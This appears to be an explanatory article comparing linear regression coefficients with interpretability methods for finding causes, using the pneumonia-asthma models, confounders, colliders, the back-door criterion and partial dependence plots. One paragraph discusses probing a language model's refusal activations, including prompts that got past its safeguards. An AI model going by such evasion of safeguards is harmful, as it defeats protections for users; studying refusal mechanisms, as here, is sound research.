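# Finding causes with trained non-linear models: causal and mechanistic interpretability compared with linear regression

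## Two questions about causes: in the model and in the world

A predictive model uses recorded facts about a case to estimate something unknown, such as a patient's chance of dying or the next word of a sentence. Linear regression, still widely used in applied statistics, multiplies each input by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds up the products. Neural networks and ensembles of decision trees, such as random forests, are non-linear, so the same change in one input can raise the output for one case and lower it for another. They often predict better than a regression, but they have no short list of coefficients to read. Interpretability research studies how such a model arrives at its outputs. Causal inference, which developed mostly separately from machine learning, studies how changing one thing would affect another.

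People who look inside a trained model often want to know what causes its output, and just as often want to use the model to learn what causes the real outcome. A *cause in the model* is an input or internal part whose change would alter the trained model's output. A *cause in the world* is a variable whose change would alter the real outcome that the data describe. Everyday talk of "important variables" does not distinguish the two. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) lists three meanings of the phrase: how far a variable moves the model's output, how much it contributes to accuracy, and how much the outcome would change if someone intervened on it, which is the only one of the three that concerns causes in the world.

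### The pneumonia models

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, the relative of linear regression for yes-or-no outcomes. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random survivor. But a less accurate system that produced readable rules had learned the strange rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

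Asthmatics with pneumonia really did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the care worked so well. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) adds that asthmatics probably also watch their breathing and seek help sooner. The project's members decided against using the neural networks on patients. They assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew ways to repair that, but they worried about what else the networks had learned that nobody could see.

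The logistic regression had learned the same thing, although people often tell this as a story about black boxes. Its one advantage was that a person could find the negative weight on asthma and change it. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a readable non-linear model to data on 14,199 patients, with 46 features each. The model adds up one curve per input and a few two-input terms, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) reports 20% lower odds of death with a history of asthma in pneumonia data from 1989, whatever class of model was used. A reduction of that size would lower a patient's predicted risk from 10.86%, the death rate among the 14,199 patients, to about 8.9%. An accurate model predicts the lower risk because asthma was associated with fewer deaths in the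 data.

The model's output is low for an asthmatic partly because of the asthma entry. If we switch that entry from 0 to 1 and hold the other inputs fixed, the output falls. The entry is therefore a cause in the model, but we can't infer from this what would happen if the hospital sent the asthmatic home. Caruana contrasts the hospital with an insurer, who needs to know how many patients will die under current care and for whom asthma should lower the estimate.

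Editing a model does not by itself make its causes match those in the world. Caruana and colleagues propose setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it as positive, which changes a cause in the model, but doctors supplied the knowledge that the sign was wrong for this purpose. Caruana warns that deleting the asthma column would not solve the problem either. Wheezing and chronic lung disease are also among the 46 features and can partly stand in for asthma.

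### The vocabulary of causes

An *intervention*, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside, which differs from observing that X has that value. A falling barometer is associated with storms, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one.

A *structural causal model* is a set of equations, each giving a variable as a function of its direct causes and noise. Zhao and Hastie use a student's grade as an example: Grade = α + β · (Hours studied) + ε. If the student studies one more hour, the grade rises by β on average. A teacher could also reverse the regression and estimate hours from grades, perhaps quite well, but giving students extra points would not change how long they studied. The reversed equation can therefore be used for prediction but is not structural, and we can't tell which equation is structural from how well each fits the data.

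The pneumonia case makes a small structural model too. The risks below are invented.

| Risk of death | Ordinary care | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| No asthma | 12% | 6% |
| Asthma | 24% | 8% |

Suppose the hospital gives intensive care to every asthmatic and to nobody else. Its records then show that 8% of asthmatics and 12% of other patients die, and a good model reproduces both numbers. The 24% and the 6% do not appear in the records.

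Intensive care is a *mediator* here, a variable through which a cause acts on an outcome. Asthma harms patients directly but also helps them by triggering better care. If we ask instead what intensive care does, asthma becomes a *confounder*, a common cause of the supposed cause and the outcome, since it affects both who gets the care and who dies. Comparing all patients who got intensive care with all who didn't suggests that it saves 4 in 100, but in the table it saves 16 in 100 asthmatics and 6 in 100 others. Buijsman's *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* uses the textbook example of a confounder, nice weather, which increases both ice cream sales and drownings.

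A *collider* is a variable that two others both influence. If people enter hospital either for a broken leg or for pneumonia, then among hospital patients those without a broken leg will have pneumonia more often, although neither condition affects the other. Holding a confounder fixed removes a false association, but an analyst cannot simply put every available variable into the model, because holding a collider fixed creates a new one.

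An *estimand* is the exact quantity that would answer the question asked. For the admission decision, it is the risk of death for asthmatics under do(ordinary care), which is 24% in the table. A different estimand is the risk under do(asthma) with the hospital's rule left in place, which is 8%. Asthma does causally lower the risk in this second sense. The claim "asthma lowers risk" is dangerous mostly because it doesn't specify the estimand.

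*Identification* means showing that the data and stated assumptions fix the estimand's value, or narrow it to a stated class of alternatives. The 24% is not identified. No asthmatic received ordinary care, so the hospital's records would look the same if the true figure were 5% or 90%, however many more patients were treated under the same rule. Giving ordinary care to a few randomly chosen asthmatics would help, but Caruana and colleagues point out that randomizing care is usually unethical. In other cases, the data only narrow the answer. In Buijsman's example, tests of statistical independence can show that two variables, A and B, are related, but not whether A causes B or B causes A.

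### Pearl's three levels

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind much of this vocabulary, sorts questions into a "ladder of causation" with three levels.

| Level | Question about the patients | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How often do asthmatics die? | Records of what happened |
| Intervention | How many would die if hospitals gave them ordinary care? | An experiment, or causal assumptions that stand in for one |
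| Counterfactual | Would this survivor of intensive care have died under ordinary care? | A model of how the outcome comes about in the individual case |

Answering a question at one level of the ladder requires information from that level or a higher one. In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, Pearl (2020) describes this rule as a theorem.

The step from intervention to counterfactual is the less familiar of the two, and the invented numbers show that even a perfect randomized trial may not provide enough information to take it. Suppose such a trial on asthmatics finds exactly the table's death rates of 24% under ordinary care and 8% under intensive care. If intensive care never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived, the chance that a patient who survived intensive care would have died under ordinary care is 16/92, or about 17%. If the 8 in 100 who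 die in intensive care would all have lived under ordinary care, that chance is 24/92, or about 26%. Both assumptions are consistent with the trial's results.

### How a neural network computes

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which uses simple calculations to turn one list of numbers into another. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write this as a⁽⁰⁾ = x for the input, a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) for each layer l, and y = a⁽ᴸ⁾ for the output of the last layer, L. The internal units' values for a given input are called *activations*. A typical layer multiplies the incoming list by a table of weights learned in training, adds constants, and passes each result through a non-linear function. One common choice, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

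Without that kink, two successive layers would be equivalent to multiplying by one table, and the whole network would be a linear model. The kink lets the effect of one input depend on the others. For example, in the one-unit network y = 3 · max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), raising x₁ from 0 to 1 leaves y at 0 when x₂ is 0, but raises y from 0 to 3 when x₂ is 1. A regression has one coefficient for x₁, which can't describe both effects.

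Most large language models use a design called the transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, called the *residual stream*, for each token's position. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result to it, so the stream at any point is the sum of everything earlier layers have added.

*Attention heads* move information between positions. For the current token, a head computes a weight for that token and each earlier one, with the weights adding up to 1, and then adds to the stream a weighted average of numbers derived from those positions. When processing "she" in "the doctor said she", a head might put most of its weight on "doctor". Blocks of non-linear units, like the one above but thousands wide, then process each position separately. At the end, one more multiplication turns the last position's stream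 into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token. Because contributions to the stream add up, an early head's contribution can reach the output directly or through any later part that takes the stream as input, so a transformer has many mediators in the causal sense.

Anyone with a network's weights can record every activation, overwrite any of them and recompute the rest, as often as they like. Activation patching does this by copying an activation from one run of the model into another. The network is in effect a structural causal model with all its equations known and no noise, apart from any random sampling of the output token. Nobody can rerun a patient this way, and causes in the world are almost never as easy to test by experiment. But experiments on the pneumonia network add no information about how asthmatics fare under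 ordinary care, because its training data included almost no asthmatics who received it.

Pearl's levels also apply inside the network. Joshi and colleagues use a language model's refusal of harmful requests as an example. Activations at some layer may predict whether the model will refuse. This is an association, and something computed in an earlier layer could be causing both the activations and the refusal. If a researcher overwrites those activations and the refusal rate changes, that is evidence of an intervention effect, at least on the prompts tested. An example of a counterfactual question is what change in activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that got past its safeguards.

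Joshi and colleagues hold that such counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too strong for claims about raw activations, since a researcher can change an activation, rerun the same prompt and observe the result. Their argument is much more convincing for claims about concepts. To find out what the model would have done "had it represented the request as harmful", a researcher must first establish which activations carry that concept and nothing else.

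### The complaint and its history

The complaint that accurate models explain too little is older than deep learning. Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001) divided statisticians into two cultures. The first, which Breiman put at 98% of statisticians, assumes an equation for how nature produces the data, often a linear regression, and interprets its coefficients. The other 2% treat nature's mechanism as unknown and judge an algorithm by how well it predicts. Breiman, who developed random forests, sided with the 2% and objected that when the majority fit a model to data, "the conclusions are about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism".

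The same point applies to algorithms. Breiman believed that more accurate prediction brings more reliable information about the underlying mechanism, and illustrated this with data on 155 hepatitis patients. A random forest misclassified 12.3% of held-out patients and logistic regression 17.4%. The forest singled out variables 12 and 17, which the regression had not ranked at the top. Either variable alone gave an error of 14.3%, and Breiman concluded that they were surrogates for each other. Their predictive accuracy doesn't show which of them a doctor should treat, if either.

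The statisticians David Cox and Bradley Efron said much of this in replies printed with the paper. Cox observed that people often want predictions for conditions unlike those in the data, such as the number of cancers if medicine used 10% fewer X-rays. Efron wrote that most statistical surveys aim to identify causal factors. Few statisticians were then equipped to help identify them. In *Statistical Modeling: Returning to its roots*, Zhao guessed that a third culture, causal modelling, still made up only 2% of the profession in 2016. According to *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), many leading statistics journals now routinely publish causal research.

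Pearl said in Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018) that "all the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting". This is the ladder argument again, that a curve fitted to observational data stays at the level of association, however well it fits. Pearl partly conceded the point in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023), an interview with the science writer Dana Mackenzie, saying that the ladder's limits no longer hold for language models because they learn from text containing causal statements by people who have done the experiments. That concession does not apply to a network trained on patient records. Pearl had already accepted a use for such a network in 2020, though, saying that an uninterpretable algorithm can safely make the predictions once a causal model has settled what to estimate and how to remove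 bias.

Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, lists causal insight among the main reasons people want interpretable models, but objects that supervised learning optimizes only for association. Any pattern a model has learned may be due to an unrecorded common cause, though interpreting the model can still suggest hypotheses for scientists to test. Lipton applies this caution to linear models too. In a regression of flu risk on vaccination, the coefficient can be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

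## What a linear regression coefficient says about causes

The coefficients in a linear regression completely describe the fitted model, with no assumptions needed. A coefficient can also measure a causal effect in the world, but only if the analyst has chosen the right control variables (other inputs included to make the comparison fair) and the right form for the equation. Lipton's flu regressions each describe their own model correctly, but their coefficients on vaccination differ, so they can't all be the effect of vaccination on flu.

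### What comes free

Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear regression, picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors. Suppose it gives Ŷ = 2X + 3Z, where Ŷ is the predicted value of Y. If we raise X by one unit and leave Z alone, the prediction rises by 2, whatever the starting values of X and Z. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, points out that only linear models have the same shape locally and globally. A short list of coefficients therefore gives every cause in the model and its strength.

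Räz distinguishes understanding a model from using it to understand the world. The weights of a linear regression can change a lot when an analyst adds or drops an input, and Räz treats this as a problem for understanding the world rather than the model. This seems right, because two regressions with different inputs are different functions, and each set of weights describes its own function exactly. The two weights on X conflict only if someone interprets both as the effect of X on Y.

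The usual notation makes it easy to mistake a regression coefficient for a causal effect. In the equation Y = βX + ε, the term βX can stand for E[Y | X], the average of Y among cases with a given value of X, or for E[Y | do(X)], the average of Y under an intervention on X. The economist Trygve Haavelmo distinguished the two meanings in the 1940s. Chen and Pearl (2013), in *Regression and Causation*, surveyed six popular econometrics textbooks and found that none had separate symbols for the two meanings and that all six called the causal equation a "regression" equation.

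An analyst can't tell the two apart by checking the prediction errors either. Least squares always makes the errors uncorrelated with the inputs, so a plot of errors against X shows no linear trend even when confounding is severe.

### The back-door criterion

Pearl's *back-door criterion* is a test of whether a set of controls is enough. It starts from a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to every variable that it directly affects. A path is any unbroken sequence of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A set of controls satisfies the criterion for the effect of X on Y if:

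1. X has no effect, direct or indirect, on any of the controls; and
2. the controls block every path between X and Y that has an arrow pointing into X.

The path X ← Z → Y runs through a confounder, Z, and controlling for Z blocks it. Controlling for B in a chain, A → B → C, also blocks the path. If B is a collider, A → B ← C, the path is already blocked, and controlling for B or anything B affects opens it.

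When the criterion holds, the effect of setting X follows from ordinary records:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = the average, over the values of the controls, of E[Y | X = x, controls]

We find the average outcome at X = x separately for each value of the controls, then weight those averages by how common each value is in the whole population. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) stresses that this formula does not assume linearity. But if E[Y | X, controls] is linear, the weighting makes no difference, and the effect of one more unit of X is its regression coefficient. So reading the coefficient causally requires both the criterion and the linear form.

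A dataset does not include a causal diagram, and rules of thumb are a poor substitute for one. Controlling for everything that precedes the supposed cause, as many textbooks advise, can introduce bias. In an example from Cinelli and colleagues, a researcher asks whether one person's civic engagement encourages another's. If altruistic people are more likely both to make friends and to get involved, friendship is a collider, because it depends on both people's altruism. A researcher who compares only pairs of friends will then find a misleading association between their engagement, even though the friendships came first. Another bad control is a variable that affects the supposed cause X and is connected with the outcome Y only through X. If an unrecorded confounder remains, adding such a variable to a linear regression increases the bias, and doubles it if the variable accounts for half of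 X's variance.

Babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with low birth weight the pattern reverses. Collider bias may also explain this reversal, a long-standing puzzle in epidemiology. If a non-smoker's baby has low birth weight, something other than smoking must have caused it, such as a birth defect or malnutrition, and that cause may be more dangerous than smoking. Comparing babies of equal weight introduces this difference, even though the comparison seems fairer.

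### One world and four regressions

The criterion is easiest to check in a world with known equations. Let Z and all the noise terms be independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

- X = Z + noise
- M = X + noise
- Y = X + M + 3Z + noise

Z is a confounder of X and Y, and M is a mediator. If someone sets X to x, then M averages x and Z does not change, so Y averages x + x = 2x. The total effect of X is therefore 2, of which 1 is direct and 1 goes through M. With unlimited data, least squares gives these results:

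| Controls | Coefficient on X | Share of Y's variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 79% |
| Z | 2 | 94% |
| M | 2.5 | 82% |
| Z and M | 1 | 97% |

The only path with an arrow into X is X ← Z → Y, so Z alone satisfies the criterion, and the regression with Z gives the total effect of 2. Adding M violates the first condition, because X affects M. The resulting coefficient of 1 is still a causal effect, but it is the direct effect, which is how much Y would change per unit of X if someone also held M fixed. Whether 2 or 1 is the right answer depends on the estimand, and 2.5 is neither effect. An analyst who chose the regression with the best fit would get the direct effect, even if the question was about the total effect.

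The 3.5 comes from the *omitted-variable formula*:

coefficient without Z = coefficient with Z + (coefficient on Z) × (slope of Z on X)

In a regression with one input, the slope is the covariance of the input and outcome (a measure of how far they vary together) divided by the variance of the input. X and Z have covariance 1, and X has variance 2, half from Z and half from noise, so the slope of Z on X is ½. The slope of Y on X is therefore 2 + 3 × ½ = 3.5. In cases where X is one unit higher, Z is half a unit higher on average, which adds 1.5 to Y.

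The formula needs the slope for predicting Z from X, which is easy to confuse with the slope for predicting X from Z. The second slope is 1, because one more unit of Z adds one unit to X, and using it would give the wrong answer, 5. Cinelli and colleagues avoid the problem by rescaling every variable to variance 1, which makes the two slopes equal. The bias is then the strength of the arrow from Z to X times the strength of the arrow from Z to Y.

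The coefficient of 3.5 is correct for prediction. Someone who only observes that X is one unit higher should expect Y to be 3.5 higher, just as Caruana's insurer should expect fewer deaths among asthmatics. But 3.5 is wrong as an estimate of the effect of X on Y, and more data don't correct it. With 200 cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.25 to 3.75, and with more cases it narrows around 3.5.

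When researchers are unsure which controls to include, some run many versions of the regression and look at the spread or average of the coefficients. The four coefficients above average 2.25, which doesn't correspond to any causal effect. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) argues that the estimand and the causal structure determine which sets of controls are admissible, so researchers can choose only among those.

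Estimating the direct effect also requires a stronger assumption than estimating the total effect. Suppose an unrecorded variable U, also with variance 1 and independent of the rest, adds U to M and 2U to Y. The regression on X and Z still gives the correct total effect of 2, because U is independent of X. But M is now a collider between X and U, so the coefficient on X in the regression on X, Z and M falls from 1 to 0. An analyst would conclude that X affects Y only through M, when half of its effect is direct.

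### What "holding Z constant" means

People often describe a coefficient like the 2 above as the effect of X "holding Z constant", although nobody has held anything constant. The *Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem* describes what least squares does instead. In the version in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the procedure has two steps:

1. Regress X on all the other inputs and keep the residuals, which are the part of X that the other inputs do not linearly predict.
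2. Regress Y on those residuals. The slope equals the coefficient on X in the full regression.

The analyst can remove the other inputs from Y as well, but this doesn't change the slope. Removing them from X is essential.

In the example, when Z is the only other input, regressing X on Z leaves the noise in X's equation, which has variance 1. One unit of that noise adds 1 to Y directly and 1 through M, so its covariance with Y is 2 and the slope is 2/1 = 2. When the other inputs are Z and M, the best linear prediction of X is (Z + M)/2. The remainder has variance ½ and covariance ½ with Y, so the slope is 1.

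A good control works because, once the analyst has removed Z's influence from X, the remaining variation in X is random, as if someone had assigned small changes in X by lottery. An experimenter creates such variation deliberately, while a regression depends on it already being in the data.

The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem does not guarantee that the variation left in a regressor after adjusting for the controls is as if randomly assigned. *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) notes that the theorem is pure linear algebra and assumes nothing about how the data arose. The theorem holds even when one of the controls is a collider. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) similarly contrasts the phrase "with other conditions remaining the same" with the algebra, which only concerns residuals. *Regression and Causality* (2020) concludes that a regression coefficient has no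 explanatory meaning until the analyst commits to a causal model and a target quantity.

### The Table 2 fallacy

In the regression on X and Z, the coefficient on Z is 3. This is the direct causal effect of Z on Y, with X held fixed. But X is a mediator: raising Z by one unit also raises X by 1, which adds another 2 to Y, so the total effect of Z is 5. A regression of Y on Z alone gives this total effect. The output of the regression on X and Z therefore lists a total effect for X and a direct effect for Z without distinguishing between them.

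In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) named the mistake of reading all the coefficients in one model the same way, after the second table of a medical paper, which often lists them together. In their example, researchers want to know how HIV infection affects the risk of stroke over ten years, and they control for smoking and age because both may affect the risk of infection and of stroke. If their causal diagram is right, the HIV coefficient gives the total effect of HIV on stroke risk. The smoking coefficient leaves out any effect of smoking that goes through HIV, and the age coefficient leaves out any effect of ageing that goes through smoking or HIV.

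The smoking and age coefficients can also be wrong outright even when the HIV coefficient is correct. Suppose an unrecorded factor affects both smoking and stroke. The researchers have to control for smoking to estimate the effect of HIV, and this also blocks the path from the unrecorded factor to HIV, so the HIV coefficient is still correct. But the unrecorded factor confounds the smoking coefficient. Controlling for smoking also biases the age coefficient, because smoking is a collider: both age and the unrecorded factor affect it.

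*On the Nuisance of Control Variables in Regression Analysis* (2020) uses a simulation to show that a control's coefficient can be far from its causal effect. Including one control was enough to estimate the main variable's effect consistently, with a coefficient of 0.970, but the control's own coefficient was not a causal effect. Adding a second control lowered the first control's coefficient to −0.016, close to its true effect of zero.

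Westreich and Greenland suggest printing only the main variable's effect and moving the controls to a footnote, or fitting a separate model for each variable of interest. They acknowledge that other researchers may need the direct effect of smoking, for instance to judge how badly failing to record it would distort a study. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* goes further, advising against interpreting confounders' coefficients at all. That is too strong as a general rule, since the 3 in the example is a valid direct effect, but it's a sensible default when the controls are likely to have unrecorded causes. The fallacy also makes it misleading to rank inputs by coefficient size, a common practice, even when every input has the same scale, because the list may mix total effects, direct effects and numbers that are not effects.

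### Why direction matters

A regression's fit is little evidence of which variable causes the other, as some invented numbers for Zhao and Hastie's example of grades and hours studied show. Suppose hours studied have variance 4, each hour adds 5 points, and everything else that affects grades contributes a variance of 100. Grades then have variance 25 × 4 + 100 = 200, and their covariance with hours is 5 × 4 = 20. Regressing grades on hours gives 20/4 = 5 points per hour, and regressing hours on grades gives 20/200 = 0.1 hours per point. Both regressions explain half of the variance.

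If the teacher gives everyone ten extra points, the second regression predicts that each student will study one more hour, but the true effect on study time is zero. Adding controls cannot fix this because, if we treat grade as the cause, the arrow from hours to grade is a back-door path. That path has no middle variable to control for, so no set of controls satisfies the back-door criterion.

Controlling for an effect of the outcome can also bias the coefficient. Suppose, with all variables rescaled to variance 1, that X has an effect of 0.5 on Y, and Y has an effect of 0.8 on a third variable. Controlling for the third variable improves the prediction of Y, but by Cinelli and colleagues' formula for this case, it reduces the coefficient on X to about 0.21. Restricting the data can cause a similar bias. Military records suggest that men in Britain and the United States became shorter in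 the nineteenth century, although childhood nutrition was improving. One possible explanation is that taller men had better civilian prospects, so the armies recruited shorter ones. Studying only soldiers would then select on an effect of height.

### When a straight line cannot remove a confounder

In the examples so far, every true relationship was linear. Now let Z be a standard normal variable, with the familiar bell curve centred on 0, and let

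- X = Z² + noise
- Y = 2X + 3Z² + noise

The noise terms are again independent with variance 1. The effect of X on Y is 2, the analyst has recorded the only confounder, and Z satisfies the back-door criterion. Yet a regression of Y on X and Z gives X a coefficient of 4.

The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell steps show why. Large positive and large negative values of Z both raise X, so the best straight line for predicting X from Z is flat. Regressing X on Z therefore removes only the average of X, and the coefficient on X is the same as with no control. Z² has variance 2, which gives X a variance of 3. The covariance of X and Y is 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12, so the coefficient is 12/3 = 4. If the analyst adds Z² to the regression, the coefficient becomes 2.

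Age could easily behave like this in a study of flu vaccination, since infants and old people may be both more likely to get vaccinated and more likely to fall ill. A regression with a linear term for age would miss much of that, even though it could truthfully be described as controlling for age. The back-door formula avoids this problem because it compares cases with the same value of Z, among which X varies only through noise. Partial dependence and double machine learning, covered in the next section, replace the straight line with a flexible predictor.

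When a treatment's effect varies between groups, a regression coefficient can differ from the average effect even if the regression adjusts for group. In the invented pneumonia table, intensive care saves 16 in 100 asthmatics and 6 in 100 other patients. Suppose one patient in five has asthma, and the hospital gives intensive care to a random half of the asthmatics and a random tenth of the others. The average effect is 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 6 = 8 lives saved per 100 patients, but a linear regression of death on intensive care and asthma gives about 10. The regression weights each patient by the variance of intensive care within their group, which is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for asthmatics and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the others. Each asthmatic therefore counts nearly three times as much as another patient. The coefficient is still a weighted average of causal effects, but a hospital deciding whether to treat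 everyone would want the average that counts each patient equally, which is 8.

A logistic regression coefficient can change when we add a cause of the outcome to the model, even without confounding. The coefficients are logarithms of odds ratios, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Imagine a randomized trial in two groups of equal size, in which a treatment raises recovery from 10% to 50% in one group and from 50% to 90% in the other. The odds ratio is 9 in both. If we pool the groups, recovery rises from 30% to 70%, and the odds ratio is about 5.4. The gain is 40 percentage points in each group and in the pooled data, and there is no confounding. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility, and *Regression and Causality* warns that many analysts don't know about it. In linear regression, a large change in a coefficient after adding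 a cause of the outcome that X does not affect can be a sign of confounding, but in logistic regression the change may come only from non-collapsibility.

Researchers could avoid some of these errors by fitting curves and interactions, but Westreich and Greenland suspect that the habit of reporting one number per variable discourages this. The extra terms make a model more realistic but take away the easily readable coefficients that made linear regression attractive.

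### Unstable coefficients

Even with the right controls and linear relationships, a coefficient may be too uncertain to use. If we reduce the variance of the noise in X's equation from 1 to 0.01 in the earlier linear world, X becomes almost a copy of Z. Very little variation in X then remains after we control for Z, so with 200 cases, the standard error of the coefficient on X rises from about 0.1 to about 1. The true effect is still 2, but an estimate of 0.5 or 3.5 would not be surprising.

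Statisticians call this problem multicollinearity and measure it with the *variance inflation factor*, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of an input's variance that the other inputs linearly predict. The factor is how many times larger the variance of the input's coefficient is than it would be if the input had the same variance but no correlation with the other inputs. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 10 is severe, and here it is 101.

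Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, studied how multicollinearity affects physicists' use of regression weights as measures of importance. One of their datasets has 21,263 superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a critical temperature. They predicted that temperature from 81 features, most of them summaries, such as averages, of the properties of each material's elements. When they fitted the regression to 500 resampled sets of 810 materials each, many weights varied between samples by at least their average size. One of the largest weights was on an average of atomic radius with a variance inflation factor of around 10,000, which means that the other features explained about 99.99% of its variance.

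Sampling noise is only part of the difficulty. With twenty times as much data, the weights stabilized, but the mean and the geometric mean of atomic mass still had weights of opposite sign, even though they are nearly the same quantity and correlate with the critical temperature in the same direction. Overfitting was not the cause, because the regression explained 73.8% of the variance on its training data and 73.5% on new data.

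A case with two inputs shows how this comes about. Rescale everything to variance 1, let the inputs have correlation r with each other, and let R₁ and R₂ be their correlations with the outcome. The weights are

w₁ = (R₁ − rR₂)/(1 − r²) and w₂ = (R₂ − rR₁)/(1 − r²)

With r = 0.98, R₁ = 0.6 and R₂ = 0.5, the weights are 2.78 and −2.22, although both inputs correlate positively with the outcome. If R₂ rises to 0.6, both weights become 0.30. The sum of the weights barely changes, from 0.56 to 0.61, while their difference falls from 5 to 0. Because the inputs almost always move together, predictions depend mostly on the sum, and the few cases where the inputs diverge determine the difference.

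Sharma and colleagues interpret the weights of similar features only if they have the same sign. This requirement is reasonable for a measure of physical importance, but two closely related variables can have opposite causal effects. A more basic problem is that the weights on the atomic-mass features don't correspond to any change a chemist would make. Replacing one element with another changes both means of atomic mass together, along with most of the other 79 features, so the effect of changing one mean alone is an estimand that few people could use.

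The usual remedies for collinearity can make a causal estimate worse. Sharma and colleagues list removing features with very large variance inflation factors as one way to simplify a model. In the example where X nearly copies Z, dropping Z barely harms prediction and brings the standard error back to about 0.1. But the coefficient on X moves to 4.97 because Z is the confounder, so the estimate is precise but no longer measures the causal effect of X. Keeping Z gives a wide interval around 2, which correctly reflects the uncertainty about that effect.

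Ridge regression keeps all the inputs but penalizes large weights, and the analyst chooses the strength of the penalty, α. In the two-input case with R₂ = 0.5, the weights of 2.78 and −2.22 become 0.68 and −0.15 when α is 0.1, and 0.23 and 0.14 when α is 1, so even the sign of the second weight depends on α. Sharma and colleagues found that ridge regression made the weights in their data much steadier, but they warn that the pattern of weights can change with α even when the predictions hardly change, and that no criterion identifies the right α for interpretation. The penalty can also bias the estimate of a causal effect, because it shrinks the confounder's coefficient as well. If X is nearly a copy of Z and the analyst rescales both to variance 1 and sets α to 0.1, the coefficient on X, converted back to its original units, settles near 2.35 instead of 2, however much data there is.

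## Estimating a causal effect with a non-linear predictor

A straight line can miss most of a confounder's influence, as the example with Z² showed. Random forests, neural networks and boosted trees (ensembles in which each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones) can fit the curve, but they have no coefficient on X. An analyst can look for the effect by changing a trained model's inputs and recording how its output responds, or use flexible models only to remove the influence of the controls and then estimate the effect with an ordinary regression.

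### Partial dependence plots

A *partial dependence plot*, which the statistician Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001, shows how a model's average output changes with one input. To find its height at x, the analyst overwrites X with x in every case, leaves the other inputs alone, runs the model f on the altered cases and averages the outputs. If C stands for all the inputs except X, the plot shows

PD(x) = the average, over the values of C, of f(x, C)

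For a linear regression, this plot is a straight line whose slope is the coefficient on X. For a non-linear model, the average can hide large differences between cases. Take the one-unit network y = 3 · max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and let x₂ be 0 in half the cases and 1 in the other half. As x₁ goes from 0 to 1, the plot rises by 1.5, but y rises by 3 in the cases where x₂ is 1 and stays at 0 in the others. Analysts therefore often add a separate curve for each case, called an *individual conditional expectation* curve.

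Zhao and Hastie noticed that this is the back-door adjustment formula for E[Y | do(X = x)], with f(x, C) in place of E[Y | X = x, C]. The substitution is reasonable because a model that minimizes squared error approximates E[Y | X, C]. Both formulas average over everyone's C, regardless of their X. This matters in the previous section's linear example, where Z confounds X and Y and the total effect of X is 2. A perfect model with inputs X and Z is f = 2X + 3Z, and its partial dependence plot for X has slope 2. If we instead average the model's outputs only over cases whose X is close to x, the slope is 3.5, because cases with different X also tend to have different Z.

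The plot always shows how X affects the model's output, but it shows how X affects Y in the world only if f is close to E[Y | X, C], C satisfies the back-door criterion, and there is *overlap*, meaning that every value of X being compared occurs at every value of C.

High accuracy on new data doesn't guarantee that f is close enough to the true function. In the world with the curved confounder, the true function 2X + 3Z² explains 98.2% of the variance of Y. The function 2.4X + 2.4Z² explains 97.7%, a difference few analysts would worry about, but its partial dependence plot overstates the effect of X by a fifth. X and Z² rise and fall together, so a model can assign part of the effect of one to the other with little loss of accuracy.

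The back-door criterion excludes any input that X affects. People who build a model for prediction usually include any input that improves accuracy, such as mediators and effects of the outcome, so their models often violate this criterion.

In the invented pneumonia records, every asthmatic and nobody else got intensive care, so there is no overlap. A tree that splits on asthma and a tree that splits on intensive care both fit these records perfectly. The partial dependence plot for intensive care shows no effect in the first tree and 4 lives saved per 100 patients in the second. Intensive care actually saved 16 lives per 100 asthmatics and 6 per 100 others. Both trees have to predict deaths for asthmatics in ordinary care, but the records contain no such patients.

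Zhao and Hastie tried the plot on data from 506 areas of Boston, which economists had used in the 1970s to estimate what people would pay for clean air. They trained three models (a random forest, boosted trees and Bayesian additive regression trees) to predict the median house price from the concentration of nitric oxides and from variables such as crime, house size and distance to jobs. In the plots, prices barely changed until the concentration reached about 0.67 parts per 10 million, and then dropped, whereas the original study had assumed a smooth relationship.

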